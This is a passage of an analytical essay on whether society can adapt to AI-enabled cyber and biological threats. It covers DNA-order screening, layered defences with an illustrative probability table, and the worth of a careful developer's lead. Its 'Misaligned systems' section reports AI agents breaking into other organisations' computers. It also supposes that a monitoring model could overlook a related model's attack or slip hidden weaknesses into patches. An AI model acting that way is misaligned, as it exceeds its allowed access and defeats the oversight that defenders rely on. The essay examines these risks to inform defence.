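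A vaccine also protects against only one pathogen or a few related ones, and an attacker can choose another, so the most useful preparations work against many diseases. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't a biosecurity expert. Cleaner indoor air would also belong on the list. The DNA checks need the most improvement, given how many suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

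An attacker with a capable model would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Acquiring these could make the biological buffer considerably longer than the gap between model releases, but nobody knows by how much.

### Misaligned systems

Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

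Defenders may also get no head start. A buffer exists because a careful developer has the dangerous ability first and can use it for defence. But if the danger is that a system pursues aims of its own, the first dangerous system may be that developer's own. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers in the summer came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

Defenders' tools may share the fault, too. If a company runs its business with one model and watches for intruders with a closely related one, the second might overlook an attack by the first, or add a hidden weakness while writing a patch. No such case is known, but AI-written patches can already introduce flaws by accident. Anthropic's code-scanning service requires a person to approve each fix before it is used, which is a good precaution but takes human attention that is already scarce. Using models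 from different developers would make a shared fault less likely, and limiting what any AI agent can access would help even if a model had bad intentions.

Adaptation helps more if the misaligned system comes from a careless developer who is months behind. By the time that system exists, defenders may have used other developers' models to fix many of the weaknesses it would need to exploit, as Karnofsky hoped.

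### One success against several layers

The strongest objection to relying on defence is that an attacker needs to find only one gap. Project Glasswing gives this objection some support, since a maintainer who patches 90 of 100 flaws still leaves ten that an attacker could exploit.

The usual reply is that a flaw gets an attacker past only one layer of defence. An intruder in a hospital's network may still need a second proof of identity, a route to the computers that matter and a way to avoid setting off alarms. Anthropic recommends such measures because they don't depend on any particular patch arriving in time.

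Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has to get through five independent layers and makes 50 separate attempts.

| Share of attempts each layer stops | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 50 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 80% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 1.6% |

Mediocre layers of defense only delay a persistent attacker, but moderate improvements to all five make a large difference. That benefit disappears if the layers fail together, as they might if one faulty AI tool controlled them all.

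Some layers limit the damage after an attack succeeds. A hospital with good offline backups might lose a day's work to ransomware instead of a month's. Limiting damage is the best answer to the objection for most cyberattacks, because it can keep a single break-in from becoming a disaster. It is a much weaker answer for a pandemic, which can spread from one release, and it doesn't help with extinction.

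### What a careful developer's lead is worth

If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers and defenders would have started using the model on the same day. Keeping the weights private helped everyone who used the following 20 weeks well, and would have helped them even if no other developer had ever done the same. Such a lead is close to a best-shot good, though its value depends on other people installing the repairs.

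Toner suggests that developers and governments can lengthen a buffer by delaying the spread of a dangerous ability for a while or by predicting it sooner. So when a careful company tests whether its model helps novices make a pathogen, the test can also protect people from a careless company that would never run one. Export controls and a hosting site's removal of models can also add some weeks to the buffer.

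The value of those weeks depends on how many flaws defenders fix in each one. In September and October, open-source maintainers patched about 26 flaws a week that Anthropic had reported to them, so another two weeks of delay like Z.ai's would have given them time to patch about 52 more. Doubling the maintainers' capacity would double the number of patches without requiring anything from Z.ai.

A leading developer can also waste its lead by moving on to new models too quickly. Toner is pessimistic about how society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. By October, Anthropic was offering vetted security teams a newer model, Mythos 5.1, while most of the possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found by May still had not been reported to the people who could fix them.
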